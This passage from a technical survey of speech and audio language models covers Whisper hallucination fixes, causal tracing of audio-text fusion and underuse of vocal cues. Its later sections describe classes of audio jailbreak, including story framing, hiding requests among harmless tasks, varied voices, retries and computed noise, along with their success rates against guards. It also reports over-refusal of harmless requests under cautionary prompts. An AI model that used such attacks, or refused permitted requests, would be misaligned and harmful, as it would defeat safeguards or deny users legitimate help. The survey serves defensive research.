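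The paper lacks a comparison with training three other heads on the same data. Training any small part of the decoder might limit the damage to speech recognition, so the result doesn't prove that these particular heads cause the hallucinations.

Tests on LibriSpeech may also not reveal the harm that such training does. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways on data in which 77% of the clips had blank transcripts. Most versions still had a word error rate near the original 3.5% on clean LibriSpeech. But they transcribed only about 60% or less of the stock phrases that were actually spoken, down from 69.8%, and their average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to at least 52%.

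Zolkepli then added the synthesised phrases to the training data to teach the model to write "thank you for watching" only when someone said it. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Its character error rate over the 58 languages was 39.8%, still worse than the original model's.

### Steering the encoder

AudioSAE (Aparin et al.) steered Whisper-small without changing its weights by shifting 100 sparse features in the last encoder layer. It counted a false detection whenever Whisper gave a non-speech clip a no-speech probability below 0.5. Steering reduced the average false detection rate over three collections from 37% to 11% but raised the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering strength almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

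Their later paper on hallucinations compares sparse-feature steering with adding a difference of mean activations. This time they changed only 25 features in Whisper-small and 10 in large-v3. They counted a clip as a hallucination if Whisper's filter would keep its output. The last column gives the character error rate for Mandarin on FLEURS.

| Model and steering | Non-speech clips counted as hallucinations | Word error rate, clean LibriSpeech | Word error rate, harder LibriSpeech | Mandarin character error rate |
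|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 21.96% |
| Small, mean difference, layer 12 | 65.55% | 3.53% | 8.75% | 32.25% |
| Small, sparse features, layer 12 | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% |
| Large-v3, mean difference, layer 32 | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 5.62% |
| Large-v3, sparse features, layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% |
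| Large-v3, sparse features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% |

Sparse features reduced hallucinations far more than the mean difference did. The abstract gives results for steering two layers of large-v3, but steering layer 32 alone looks better. Steering the other layer too lowers the hallucination rate by less than two points and makes English and Mandarin transcripts clearly worse. It also increases hallucinations on two of the three test collections.

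The damage to Mandarin makes this form of steering unsuitable for a multilingual product. Aparin and colleagues partly blame the sparse autoencoder, which they trained without Chinese speech. Inserting the autoencoder without steering raised the Mandarin error rate to 30.4% for the small model and 19.1% for large-v3, averaged over layers. Error rates with steering were much higher, so steering probably causes most of the harm. The features chosen to suppress noise may also carry information that Whisper uses to transcribe Mandarin.

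The labels are also a problem because Aparin and colleagues derived them from the filter's two scores, not from the text Whisper produced. They used the same labels to train the classifier that selected the features. Steering can therefore succeed by raising the no-speech probability or lowering the decoder's confidence, even if the decoder still outputs the same sentence. Software that applies the filter would then discard the sentence, but vLLM, which lacks the filter, would keep it in the transcript.

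This also undermines the paper's comparison with *Calm-Whisper*, because one hallucination rate counts clips that pass the filter and the other counts clips with any output. On UrbanSound8K, the reported rates were 19.88% with two-layer steering and 15.51% with the fine-tuned heads.

### Projection and voice activity detection

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* changes the decoder's activations instead. The researchers compared non-speech clips that made Whisper write text with clips that it rejected. In layer 28 of large-v3, they found the four directions along which the two groups differed most. If the rows of $B$ hold these directions, the method removes them from an activation $\mathbf{h}$, written as a row:

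$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}B^{\top}B$$

Removing the directions for every recording makes Whisper reject about a tenth of real speech. The gated version first runs Whisper normally, then decodes again with the directions removed only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

The study compares the method with simpler remedies, including WhisperX's speech detector (a voice activity detector). It counts any text left after applying Whisper's no-speech threshold as a hallucination. The hallucination figures are averages over three collections of sounds. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for clean LibriSpeech and the second for the harder set.

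| Method, with Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate | Real speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 4.06% / 5.87% | 0.04% / 0% |
| No-speech threshold lowered to 0.5 | 46.0% | 4.15% / 5.87% | 0.08% / 0% |
| Removing listed phrases | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Projection on every recording | 0.85% | 12.95% / 13.13% | 10.50% / 11.47% |
| Gated projection | 4.09% | 6.17% / 6.57% | 2.86% / 1.40% |
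| WhisperX's voice activity detector | 5.24% | 2.67% / 4.74% | 0% / 0% |

The researchers consider gated projection a favourable trade-off, but the detector looks better on their figures. It leaves text on about one more clip in a hundred than gated projection does, but it rejects no speech and has less than half the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech. WhisperX also divides recordings differently, which may explain part of the lower error rate.

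Simple remedies also work well together. On speech with added sounds, Barański and colleagues got a word error rate of 8.0% with Silero alone and 6.5% when they also removed loops and a list of stock phrases.

Detectors also make mistakes. According to *Calm-Whisper*, Silero classifies only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, correctly. It also discards quiet speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested dictation with Whisper large-v3 in a normal voice and in a whisper. When Silero removed the audio it classified as silence, the word error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, mostly because of missing words. These 16 messages came from one speaker, but the rate also rose from 11.5% to 38.3% on whispered recordings of 107 other people.

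The choice of detector made a large difference. Replacing Silero with TEN VAD gave rates of 10.7% and 14.4%. TEN VAD classified 79% of short slices of the whispered messages as speech, compared with 37% for Silero. It was less effective on silence and noise, where Whisper still produced text for two of ten clips, compared with none with Silero and six when no audio was dropped. Mansoor and colleagues work for a company that makes dictation software, and they have released their code and English recordings.

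For ordinary speech, a voice activity detector is the best first remedy, but developers should test it on whispers and weak voices before using it to delete audio. Steering and projection might preserve more whispered speech, but they have been tested mainly on read speech. Adding a decoder probe would help detect sentences that the model invents during speech.

### Where the fault lies

Repetition loops and text generated over noise probably have different causes. The evidence suggests that loops arise from the connection between the decoder and the audio, because patching cross-attention worked and patching self-attention did not.

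Text hallucinated over noise is harder to trace to one part of the model, because changes to either the encoder or the decoder reduce it. Aparin and colleagues argue that the problem is not only in the decoder, since steering the encoder works. But the decoder depends on the encoder's output, so making that output resemble a rejected clip's could stop the decoder from producing text even if only the decoder were faulty.

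Zolkepli's experiments suggest a role for feed-forward layers. Zolkepli trained small added matrices in only the attention blocks of some versions of the model, and in the feed-forward blocks too in others. When the training data contained the spoken phrases, including the feed-forward blocks reduced hallucinated text over voice-free recordings in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. Without those phrases, including them made no consistent difference. Zolkepli concludes that learning to stop "lives in the feed-forward layers". But the layers where a model most easily learns a new behaviour may not be the ones that produced the old behaviour, and *Calm-Whisper* removed most hallucinated text over city noise by training attention heads alone.

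*Calm-Whisper* also provides the best evidence about the encoder, because the researchers left it unchanged. After they trained 96 decoder heads, Whisper produced no text for 84% of the noise clips and still transcribed audiobooks almost as well as before. The encoder's output must therefore already distinguish most city noise from clear speech, and the original decoder does not use the difference. This may not hold for whispered or very quiet speech, since the encoder's output for it could be much closer to its output for noise.

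## How audio language models use what they hear

Audio language models don't always use the information they encode, just as Whisper doesn't always use what it encodes about noise. When asked, some can tell that a speaker is a child, yet they answer the child's question as if they had only read a transcript. To find out why, researchers trace how information from a recording reaches the answer.

### Causal tracing

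Causal tracing is activation patching organised into three runs. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, adapted it from work on text models. Their prompt asks for the speaker's gender, for example, lists the options and ends with "The speaker's gender is", so the next token is the answer. The clean run uses the real recording, and the corrupted run replaces it with silence of the same length. The patched run also uses silence but restores chosen activations from the clean run. Each run gives a probability for the correct answer, and the recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

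$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 0.90 with the recording and 0.40 with silence. If restoring one layer raises it from 0.40 to 0.75, the recovery rate is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. The rate is less stable when silence lowers the probability only slightly. If the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50, a change of only 0.02 gives a recovery rate of 0.4.

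Chen, Huang and Lee exclude recordings that the model gets wrong, recordings it still gets right when silence replaces the audio, and recordings where silence doesn't lower the probability of the correct answer. Their results therefore cover only cases where the audio helped the model answer correctly. For example, if a model outputs "male" whenever the audio is silent, the gender test excludes every male speaker.

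### Early, gradual and late fusion

To find the layer by which information from the audio reaches the text tokens, researchers restored all the text tokens' activations at one layer and left the audio positions silent. A high recovery rate means that the text tokens already contain the necessary information from the recording at that layer. The questions concerned animal sounds, emotion, gender and language.

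In DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5, the rate climbed gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. Voxtral peaked earlier than either family on emotion and gender.

Chen, Huang and Lee suggest that developers could save computation by treating the early layers of late-fusing models as text processors. The experiment doesn't support this, because it restores only text positions. Those early layers may do essential work on the audio vectors before the text positions attend to them. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed the audio positions and found such work around layer 7 in the related Qwen2.5-Omni and in Kimi-Audio. From that layer on, the probes identified the intent of spoken commands much better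 and the speaker's age, gender and emotion worse.

When text tokens were restored one at a time, the last token gave the highest recovery in every model. Chen, Huang and Lee call it an information bottleneck. This result is partly unavoidable because the model computes its answer from the last token's activation, so restoring that activation at the final layer must restore the clean answer. The much weaker effect of earlier tokens is more informative. The main exception was the list of options, where restoring tokens in the middle layers had a noticeable effect for animal sounds in the Qwen models and for language in DeSTA and Voxtral. Processing the options may cause the model to look up the relevant sound. Chen, Huang and Lee propose that the lack of a peak at the options could indicate that the model is guessing, but they did not test this.

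### Whether silence is neutral

The recovery rate depends on how the model responds to silence. Using silence removes the speaker but doesn't make the input neutral. Whisper often invents text from silent clips, and DeSTA2.5 uses Whisper's encoder. Chen, Huang and Lee, however, call silence a strict and neutral baseline that contains no information about the answer.

*When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025), which shares an author with the tracing paper, provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave six models written questions that needed no audio and attached five seconds of silence, noise or everyday sounds. Adding silence changed whether Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered correctly on 10.2% of school maths problems, compared with 9.6% for noise. Its accuracy stayed at 79.15% because the changes cancelled out. For Phi-4-Multimodal, silence changed 13.0% of the results and noise changed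 14.4%. DeSTA2.5-Audio and two Voxtral models were also unstable, and longer silences made the tested models less stable.

These changes don't prove that the tracing results are wrong. Li and colleagues compared silence with no audio, and one altered word in a long written solution can change the final number, whereas causal tracing looks at a single next token. But if silence makes a model more likely to answer "male", a patch could raise the probability of "female" merely by removing that bias, without supplying much information about the voice. Repeating the test with noise, and with a man reading the same sentence, would show whether the same fusion depths appear.

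### Prosody that models encode but underuse

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) avoids the problem of silence by comparing recordings of the same words. To explain why audio language models misjudge prosody, it distinguishes three failures. In a perception failure, the audio encoder or projector loses the cue. In an interpretation failure, the text model represents the wrong category, such as "statement" for a question. In an underuse failure, the text model represents the right category but the answer doesn't reflect it.

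They tested four models on three collections of recordings. In one, 72 speakers read three short sentences, such as "He is on the lilo", as both statements and questions. One of the three statement-question pairs also changes a pronoun. In the other two, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak the same sentences in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice. They excluded one pairing because the model had been trained on that collection, which left eleven combinations of model and task.

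To see what the text model represents, Peng and Nuchged applied the logit lens at the answer position. In eight of the eleven combinations, the late layers ranked the categories well, with an AUC between 0.81 and 1.00. To see what the model does with this, they compared its answers under three conditions: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with the cue written out, as in "The speaker says (with anger)". The measure is the share of the available improvement that the recording achieves:

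$$\text{share} = \frac{R_{\text{audio}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}{R_{\text{written cue}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}$$

$R$ is the share of questions the model recognises as questions or, for emotion, the average over the four emotions. If a model scores 20% from the transcript, 45% from the recording and 90% with the written cue, the recording provides 25/70, or 36%, of the gain that the written cue provides.

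| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-Multimodal | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | 36%, underuse | 31%, underuse | 30%, underuse | 0%, underuse |
| Emotion, CREMA-D | 48%, underuse | 23%, perception | 92%, little or no failure | in training data |
| Emotion, VESUS | 24%, partly interpretation | 16%, perception | 43%, underuse | 59%, underuse |

In seven of the eleven combinations, the models underused the cue even though the prompts asked about it directly, with questions such as "Does the speaker sound happy or sad?"

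The evidence is weaker for intonation than for emotion. AUC measures only whether questions tend to score higher than statements, but Peng and Nuchged also estimated how many bits of information a linear classifier could extract from the same activations. For emotion, the strong cases held about 1.5 to 1.75 of a possible 2 bits. For intonation, three of the four models held only 0.23 to 0.41 of 1 bit, and for Audio Flamingo 3 the margin of error includes zero. The figure for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.32 bits, corresponds to about 82% accuracy for a classifier that is equally confident about every clip. The written cue is unambiguous, so even a model that used all its information about intonation would fall short of the reference. Missing information therefore explains some of the apparent underuse.

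DeSTA2.5's activations separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every recording. It may be so strongly biased toward that answer that the distinction never changes its output.

Peng and Nuchged then intervened at the answer position, either steering with the average activation difference between two categories or patching in the activation from a matching clip of the opposite category. Every intervention moved the answer in the expected direction. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a strong enough intervention raised the share of angry CREMA-D clips labelled angry from 36.6% to 100%, but strong interventions also switched some neutral clips to "angry". Peng and Nuchged say that the intervention biases the answer rather than restoring the correct one. It also acts late, at about layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni, where steering towards "angry" is almost certain to favour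 that word.

Peng and Nuchged found readable emotion in late layers, but Yang and colleagues' probes could no longer detect emotion or age after layer 7 of the same model. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues averaged the audio positions, while Peng and Nuchged read the position where the answer begins, after a question about the cue. Information about emotion may reach the answer position in early layers, before it fades at the audio positions. If so, a model might pick up a speaker's mood when asked about it but miss it in ordinary conversation. Nobody has tested this explanation.

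Adding a written transcript can also make a model use the audio less. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on emotionally neutral sentences spoken with emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni named the emotion correctly in 34.0% of cases from the recording alone, but in only 19.8% when it also received the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript. On sarcastic speech, where the tone contradicts the words, all five models that accept audio scored between 35.8% and 38.5% from the recording, below the 39.0% they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion. These scores don't show whether the models missed the sarcastic tone or detected it but failed to use it.

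### When the text contradicts the recording

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox receive a recording together with a faulty transcript. In one example, the two sources disagree about whether open or closed stations appear in normal font, and the model must choose between "open" and "closed". Other conflicts concern a number, a time or a negation.

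Ultravox followed the text in 56% to 66% of cases, whichever source came first. Qwen2-Audio followed it in about 70% of cases when the text came last, but in only about half when the audio came last. Its choice of source therefore partly reflects a bias toward the most recent input.

To find the components behind these choices, Cho and colleagues used attribution patching with integrated gradients. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every component. This method estimates all the effects together, using activations from a clean sentence and a counterfactual one with the key fact changed:

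$$S(v) = \left(a_v^{\text{clean}} - a_v^{\text{cf}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{a_v} F(\tilde{e}_k)$$

The first factor is how much component $v$ changes between the two sentences. The second is how strongly the score $F$, the model's preference for one option over the other, responds to a small change in $v$. The method averages this response over $K = 5$ inputs $\tilde{e}_k$ between the counterfactual sentence and the clean one. Cho and colleagues did this separately for written and spoken sentences and kept the highest-scoring components as a text circuit and an audio circuit. These circuits are not small, since reproducing most of the model's behaviour took 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

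They then replaced each circuit's activations with average values. The table shows how often the model followed the audio.

| Conflict | Qwen2-Audio, unchanged | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Number | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Time | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. Their results show that audio information survives the conflict, but they can be explained without suppression. Suppose the text adds 3 points to the score for "closed" and the audio adds 2 points to the score for "open". The model answers "closed", and removing the text's contribution changes the answer to "open", even though the text never altered the audio's representation. Removing the audio circuit usually made Qwen2-Audio follow the text more, which by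 the same reasoning would mean that audio suppresses text. A better test would measure whether the audio's content becomes harder to read from the activations when conflicting text is present.

Cho and colleagues tried back-patching because deleting a fifth of a network's components is not a practical remedy. They recorded the activations at the audio positions in late layers, inserted them into earlier layers and ran the model again. Over eight languages, the average rate of following the audio rose from 0.35 to 0.46. Qwen2-Audio gained 0.16 on average and Ultravox 0.07. In English, Qwen2-Audio gained 0.10 and Ultravox gained 0.03, which is within its margin of error.

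Cho and colleagues treat 0.5, where the model follows each source equally often, as the balanced result. These rates therefore don't measure accuracy in the usual sense. If the recording is genuine and the transcript faulty, a model at 0.5 is wrong half the time. The main tests used synthetic speech, and the best layers varied with the language and the prompt. The conflicts involved only literal words, so the study doesn't show whether back-patching would make a model attend to tone of voice.

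### Attention heads that specialise in audio

Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, looked for attention heads whose attention to the recording predicts whether the model answers correctly. They studied Qwen2-Audio and R1-AQA, a model built on the same backbone and trained further to answer questions about audio. Each has 1,024 heads. For every head, they measured how much of the last prompt token's attention goes to audio positions, correlated this with whether the answer was correct, and kept the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative. The selection could therefore include heads that attend more to audio when the model answers wrongly, so "audio specialist" is a loose description.

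For the intervention, they ran each question with the recording and again with silence. They took the difference between the two activations at every layer $\ell$ that contains a chosen head, and added it to the model's final activation:

$$\mathbf{h}^{*} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}} + \beta \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{audio}} - \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{silence}}\right)$$

The weight $w_\ell$ is the share of the 20 heads in that layer, and $\beta$ sets the strength. This amplifies whatever the recording changed. On MMAU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, accuracy rose 8.05 points to 57.25% for Qwen2-Audio and 4.90 points to 69.40% for R1-AQA. When the layers were chosen using 20 random heads instead, each model gained only about 2 points.

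This control doesn't isolate the effect of the heads, because the formula uses them only to choose and weight layers. In Qwen2-Audio, the 20 heads lie in nine layers, all but one between 18 and 26, the range where causal tracing found audio reaching the text positions. Twenty random heads would usually be spread over about 15 layers across the whole network, including early ones where the text positions have received little from the recording. The advantage may come from using the right depth, and random heads drawn from layers 18 to 26 would be a fairer comparison. Changing the outputs of the selected heads directly gave a smaller gain for Qwen2-Audio, to 54.30%, while random heads gave almost none.

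The method roughly doubles the computation because every question needs a second run, which again uses silence as the baseline. Both models share a backbone and answered only multiple-choice questions, so the method's effect on open conversation is unknown.

### When the voice should change the answer

Underuse matters for safety when the words are harmless and only the voice signals a risk. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases. In one task, a child asks how to use a power drill. In others, an angry speaker asks about a sharp knife, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. A response counts as adapted only if it mentions the cue and then warns or declines. Every prompt includes a general reminder that the voice and background might matter, so the test is easier than ordinary use.

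Qwen3-Omni identified a child's voice 90.0% of the time when asked, but adapted its answer in only 0.5% of cases. It gave a direct answer in 98.2%. GPT-4o-Audio never adapted to a child's voice. Gemini-3-Pro, which had the highest overall score in the benchmark, also recognised more than it acted on:

| Cue, Gemini-3-Pro | Recognised when asked | Adapted to the voice or sound | Adapted when the cue was written out |
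|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry speech | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |

When the text states that the speaker is a child or has slurred speech, the model usually responds appropriately. Gemini-3-Pro often missed anger in the audio, but it also adapted in only a third of cases when the text stated that the speaker was angry, so better recognition of anger alone would not fix the problem. Kimi-Audio recognised a child's voice in only 1.3% of cases, so its failure begins with perception.

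A stronger reminder helps somewhat. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *ParaBridge* that an instruction to attend to the voice raised the average rate of adapted answers in a reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni from 14.6% to 29.0%. They then trained the model to adapt its answers without being reminded. The model wrote answers without the reminder, and training moved each next-token prediction towards the one the same model would make with it. This raised the rate to 40.3% with little loss of general ability. For a child's voice, however, the rate rose only from 6.1% to 18.4%, about the same as with the reminder alone (17.1%).

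Yang and colleagues got much larger gains by training on example answers written for each kind of speaker. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni adapted to the child on 5 of 70 risky questions and Kimi-Audio on 3. Fine-tuning layers 0 to 14 raised these figures to 68 and 69, and both models still answered adults as adults. But the training and test recordings used synthetic child voices from the same provider. In a similar test on gender, Kimi-Audio's adaptation rate fell from 96.5% to 68.5% with new synthetic voices, so the child-safety result may not carry over fully to real children.

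The evidence for distress and sarcasm is less direct. It is reasonable to infer that a model could hear someone sob "I'm fine" and respond only to the words, but no study here gave a model harmless words in a sarcastic or tearful voice and measured whether its reply was dangerous.

One workaround is to describe the speaker's voice in text. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) presents a system for crisis hotlines that adds notes such as "trembling voice, obvious sobbing" to the transcript before a language model rates the caller's risk. This approach relies on models responding better to written cues than to vocal ones, but the system can only note distress that it detects.

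## How often spoken requests defeat a model's refusals

An audio jailbreak is a spoken or acoustically altered input that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse from any speaker, because the words themselves are harmful. A child's question about a power drill, by contrast, is risky only because the voice is a child's.

Researchers measure jailbreaks with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that refused everything would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so judging a model requires both rates.

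Most models refuse harmful requests made in plain speech. In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues found refusal rates above 91% for GPT-4o-Audio and every open model they tested. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests in written English and 92.1% in clear speech.

### Four classes of attack

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by what the attacker changes:

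- **Wording.** The attacker places the request inside a story, for example, or among harmless tasks. Many of these attacks are text jailbreaks read aloud.
- **Manner of speaking.** The request stays the same, but the accent, emotion, age or speed of the voice changes. Feng and colleagues also include translation into another language here, although that changes the words.
- **Signal.** The attacker processes the recording, either with ordinary effects such as echo and compression or with noise computed to mislead a model.
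- **Internal representation.** The attacker manipulates the model's audio tokens or encoder vectors, which requires access to at least part of the model.

Researchers used computed noise against speech recognisers before audio language models existed. They found small changes to a waveform that produced a wrong transcript, an error a reader may notice. Later work on Whisper found short sounds that disrupt its output on many different recordings. In language models with audio encoders, the same kind of noise can change whether the model refuses a request, even though a listener still hears the same words. Some voice assistants can also operate other software, so a successful attack may lead to an unauthorised action as well as a harmful answer.

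### Ten models and the same 200 requests

Most studies choose their own models, requests and scoring rules, so their attack success rates are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark. They converted the requests to speech and gave the models only the audio. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

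The first seven rows of the table give attack success rates, averaged over the ten models.

| | No defence | Audio guard | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Story framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied speaking styles, any of 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
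| Varied signal processing, any of 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of these six rows | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Story framing makes a harmful answer about five times as likely as a plain request does, but the effect varies widely between models. It succeeded 86% of the time on Voxtral Small but 5% of the time on Audio Flamingo 3, where plain requests got harmful answers 22% of the time. Larger models aren't necessarily safer, since Voxtral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had an average attack success rate of 54.0%, compared with 41.5% for the three-billion-parameter Voxtral Mini.

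### One success in twenty tries

The 45.8% success rate for speaking styles can't be compared with the 37.6% for story framing. For the speaking-style test, Feng and colleagues made 20 recordings of each request and counted a success if any of them got a harmful answer, while story framing had only one try. Twenty independent tries with a 3% chance each would produce at least one success about 46% of the time, and 3% is less than half the success rate of a plain request. A high success rate over 20 tries therefore doesn't prove that changing the voice weakens refusals. It would be fairer to give story framing 20 tries too, or to compare the speaking styles with 20 ordinary recordings of each request.

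The any-of-20 rate is still relevant to a service that lets people retry freely, but preparing and testing 20 speaking styles took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for one story.

The speaking-style result also depends heavily on translation. Of the 2,000 recordings, 1,717 were in languages other than English, so the test can't separate the effect of accent or emotion from the effect of language.

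*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, changing one property of the speech at a time. The average attack success rate stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% across male and female voices, four English accents, several speech generators and human speakers. Changing the language had a larger effect. Accent did affect some models. A British accent, for example, raised the rate for Spirit LM from 27.2% to 39.8% and lowered it for SALMONN from 38.6% to 19.1%.

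Peng and colleagues also report that harmful requests succeed more often in speech (21.5%) than in text (17.0%). Nearly all of this gap comes from one model, LLaMA-Omni, which gave harmful answers to 9.6% of written requests and 58.9% of spoken ones. The other eleven models average about 18% for both speech and text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) likewise found no consistent difference between speech and text across models. Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech, while Qwen2 tended to give more toxic answers to text.

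### Guards, prompts and their price

The audio guard in the comparison by Feng and colleagues is VoiceShield, a small classifier based on Whisper. It checks each recording before the audio language model receives it and answers blocked requests with a fixed refusal. A separate check can be useful because a model may recognise a harmful request and still comply. When asked, Gemini-3-Flash labelled 78.4% of the written English jailbreak prompts in VoxSafeBench as unsafe, but it refused only 17.4% of them when it had to respond.

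VoiceShield stopped nearly all requests with explicit jailbreak wording and more than half of the stories that would otherwise have succeeded. It barely affected requests placed among harmless tasks, perhaps because most of each recording was benign. It also did little against attacks that varied the speaking style. To stop such an attack, a guard must block every version that would succeed, and most versions were not in English. Feng and colleagues don't report how well the guard works in each language.

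The cautionary prompt is an instruction to answer harmless requests normally and refuse those that seek practical help with harm. It reduced the success rate of every attack in the table, including the two that allowed 20 tries, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests. Compared with no defence, the guard lowered average attack success by 8.0 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by 13.6, while the prompt lowered attack success by 18.1 points and raised those refusals by 29.0. Under both defences, attack success fell by about 0.6 points for each one-point rise in refusals of harmless requests, so the prompt mainly made the models more cautious overall.

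These rates probably overstate how often the models would refuse harmless requests in everyday use, because many of the harmless requests tested touch on sensitive subjects such as drugs or violence. The increase in refusals also depends on the model. The prompt raised Voxtral Small's refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 51%, but MiDashengLM's only from 5% to 14%. It also cut MiDashengLM's average attack success from 32.0% to 10.7%. Developers therefore need to test a prompt on the model they plan to use.

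A filter can also check the model's answer instead of the request. Peng and colleagues found that one such filter, Llama Guard 3, cut the success rate of plain spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4%. Averaged over plain requests and eight kinds of attack, the rate fell only from 53.7% to 35.7%. Repeated attempts were again hard to stop, with the filter lowering success from 90.4% to 82.1% when an attacker could use any of 40 persuasive rewordings.

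Peng and colleagues conclude that answer filters hardly reduce a model's usefulness. But they measured usefulness with general-knowledge quiz questions, whose answers contain nothing for a safety filter to block. Harmless requests about sensitive subjects would be a better test.

Models also wrongly refuse harmful-sounding speech when background sound gives it an innocent explanation. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined such speech with sounds from settings such as kitchens, farms and video games. The 12 models tested refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of these recordings. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate of every model, so the models evidently made poor use of the sounds. A safety prompt raised refusals, in some cases to 100%.

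Asking the models to reason about the whole scene first reduced wrongful refusals from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio. Yang, Chun and colleagues don't report whether the same instruction made the models answer more harmful requests. If a model relaxes its refusals when it detects an innocent setting, attackers can easily exploit this by playing kitchen noise behind a harmful request.

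### Transcribing first and filtering the text

Another defence transcribes the recording and applies a text filter. Developers can then use filters built for written chat, and people can read the text that was checked. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, use Whisper large-v3 to transcribe the speech and a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, a text model, to filter it. The filter classified the content correctly in 93.6% of the speech recordings in their own benchmark. Although they trained it only on English, it outperformed the original Gemma model in all 17 languages they tested.

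This method should work well when an attacker changes the signal but not the words. Feng and colleagues checked a sample of their processed recordings with Whisper large-v3 and found an average word error rate of 1.9%. A text filter would therefore receive nearly the same sentence in each of the 20 versions and usually give the same result, so retrying would help the attacker little. Nobody has tested this on the same recordings, since VoiceShield classifies the audio itself.

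Transcription errors can make the filter miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. If the recogniser misses or mishears a key word, a harmful request may pass. If it transcribes background noise as a threat, as Whisper occasionally does, the filter may block a caller who said nothing wrong. Kang and colleagues prepared their filter for errors by converting text to speech, transcribing it again and training on the result. This probably helps less with errors in whispers or noisy rooms than with those in clean synthetic speech. Computed noise is also a problem because the recogniser and the audio language model process the recording with different networks, so the noise might mislead one and not the other.

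Even a perfect transcript leaves out the speaker and the setting. In the VoxSafeBench tests of children's voices and slurred speech, the words are harmless by design, so a text filter has nothing to detect. A text filter also misses gunshots or sexual sounds without speech. When two people talk at once, the transcript may contain only the louder speaker's words. VoxSafeBench includes recordings in which a harmless request partly covers an unsafe one. For every model, at least 46.8% of the unsafe answers to these recordings were to requests the model handled safely when it received them alone.

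AudioGuard therefore adds a second detector that works on the sound. It gives each vocal or acoustic cue $k$, such as a child's voice, a score $s_k$, while the text filter gives each kind of content $\ell$ a score $c_\ell$. A rule can then combine them:

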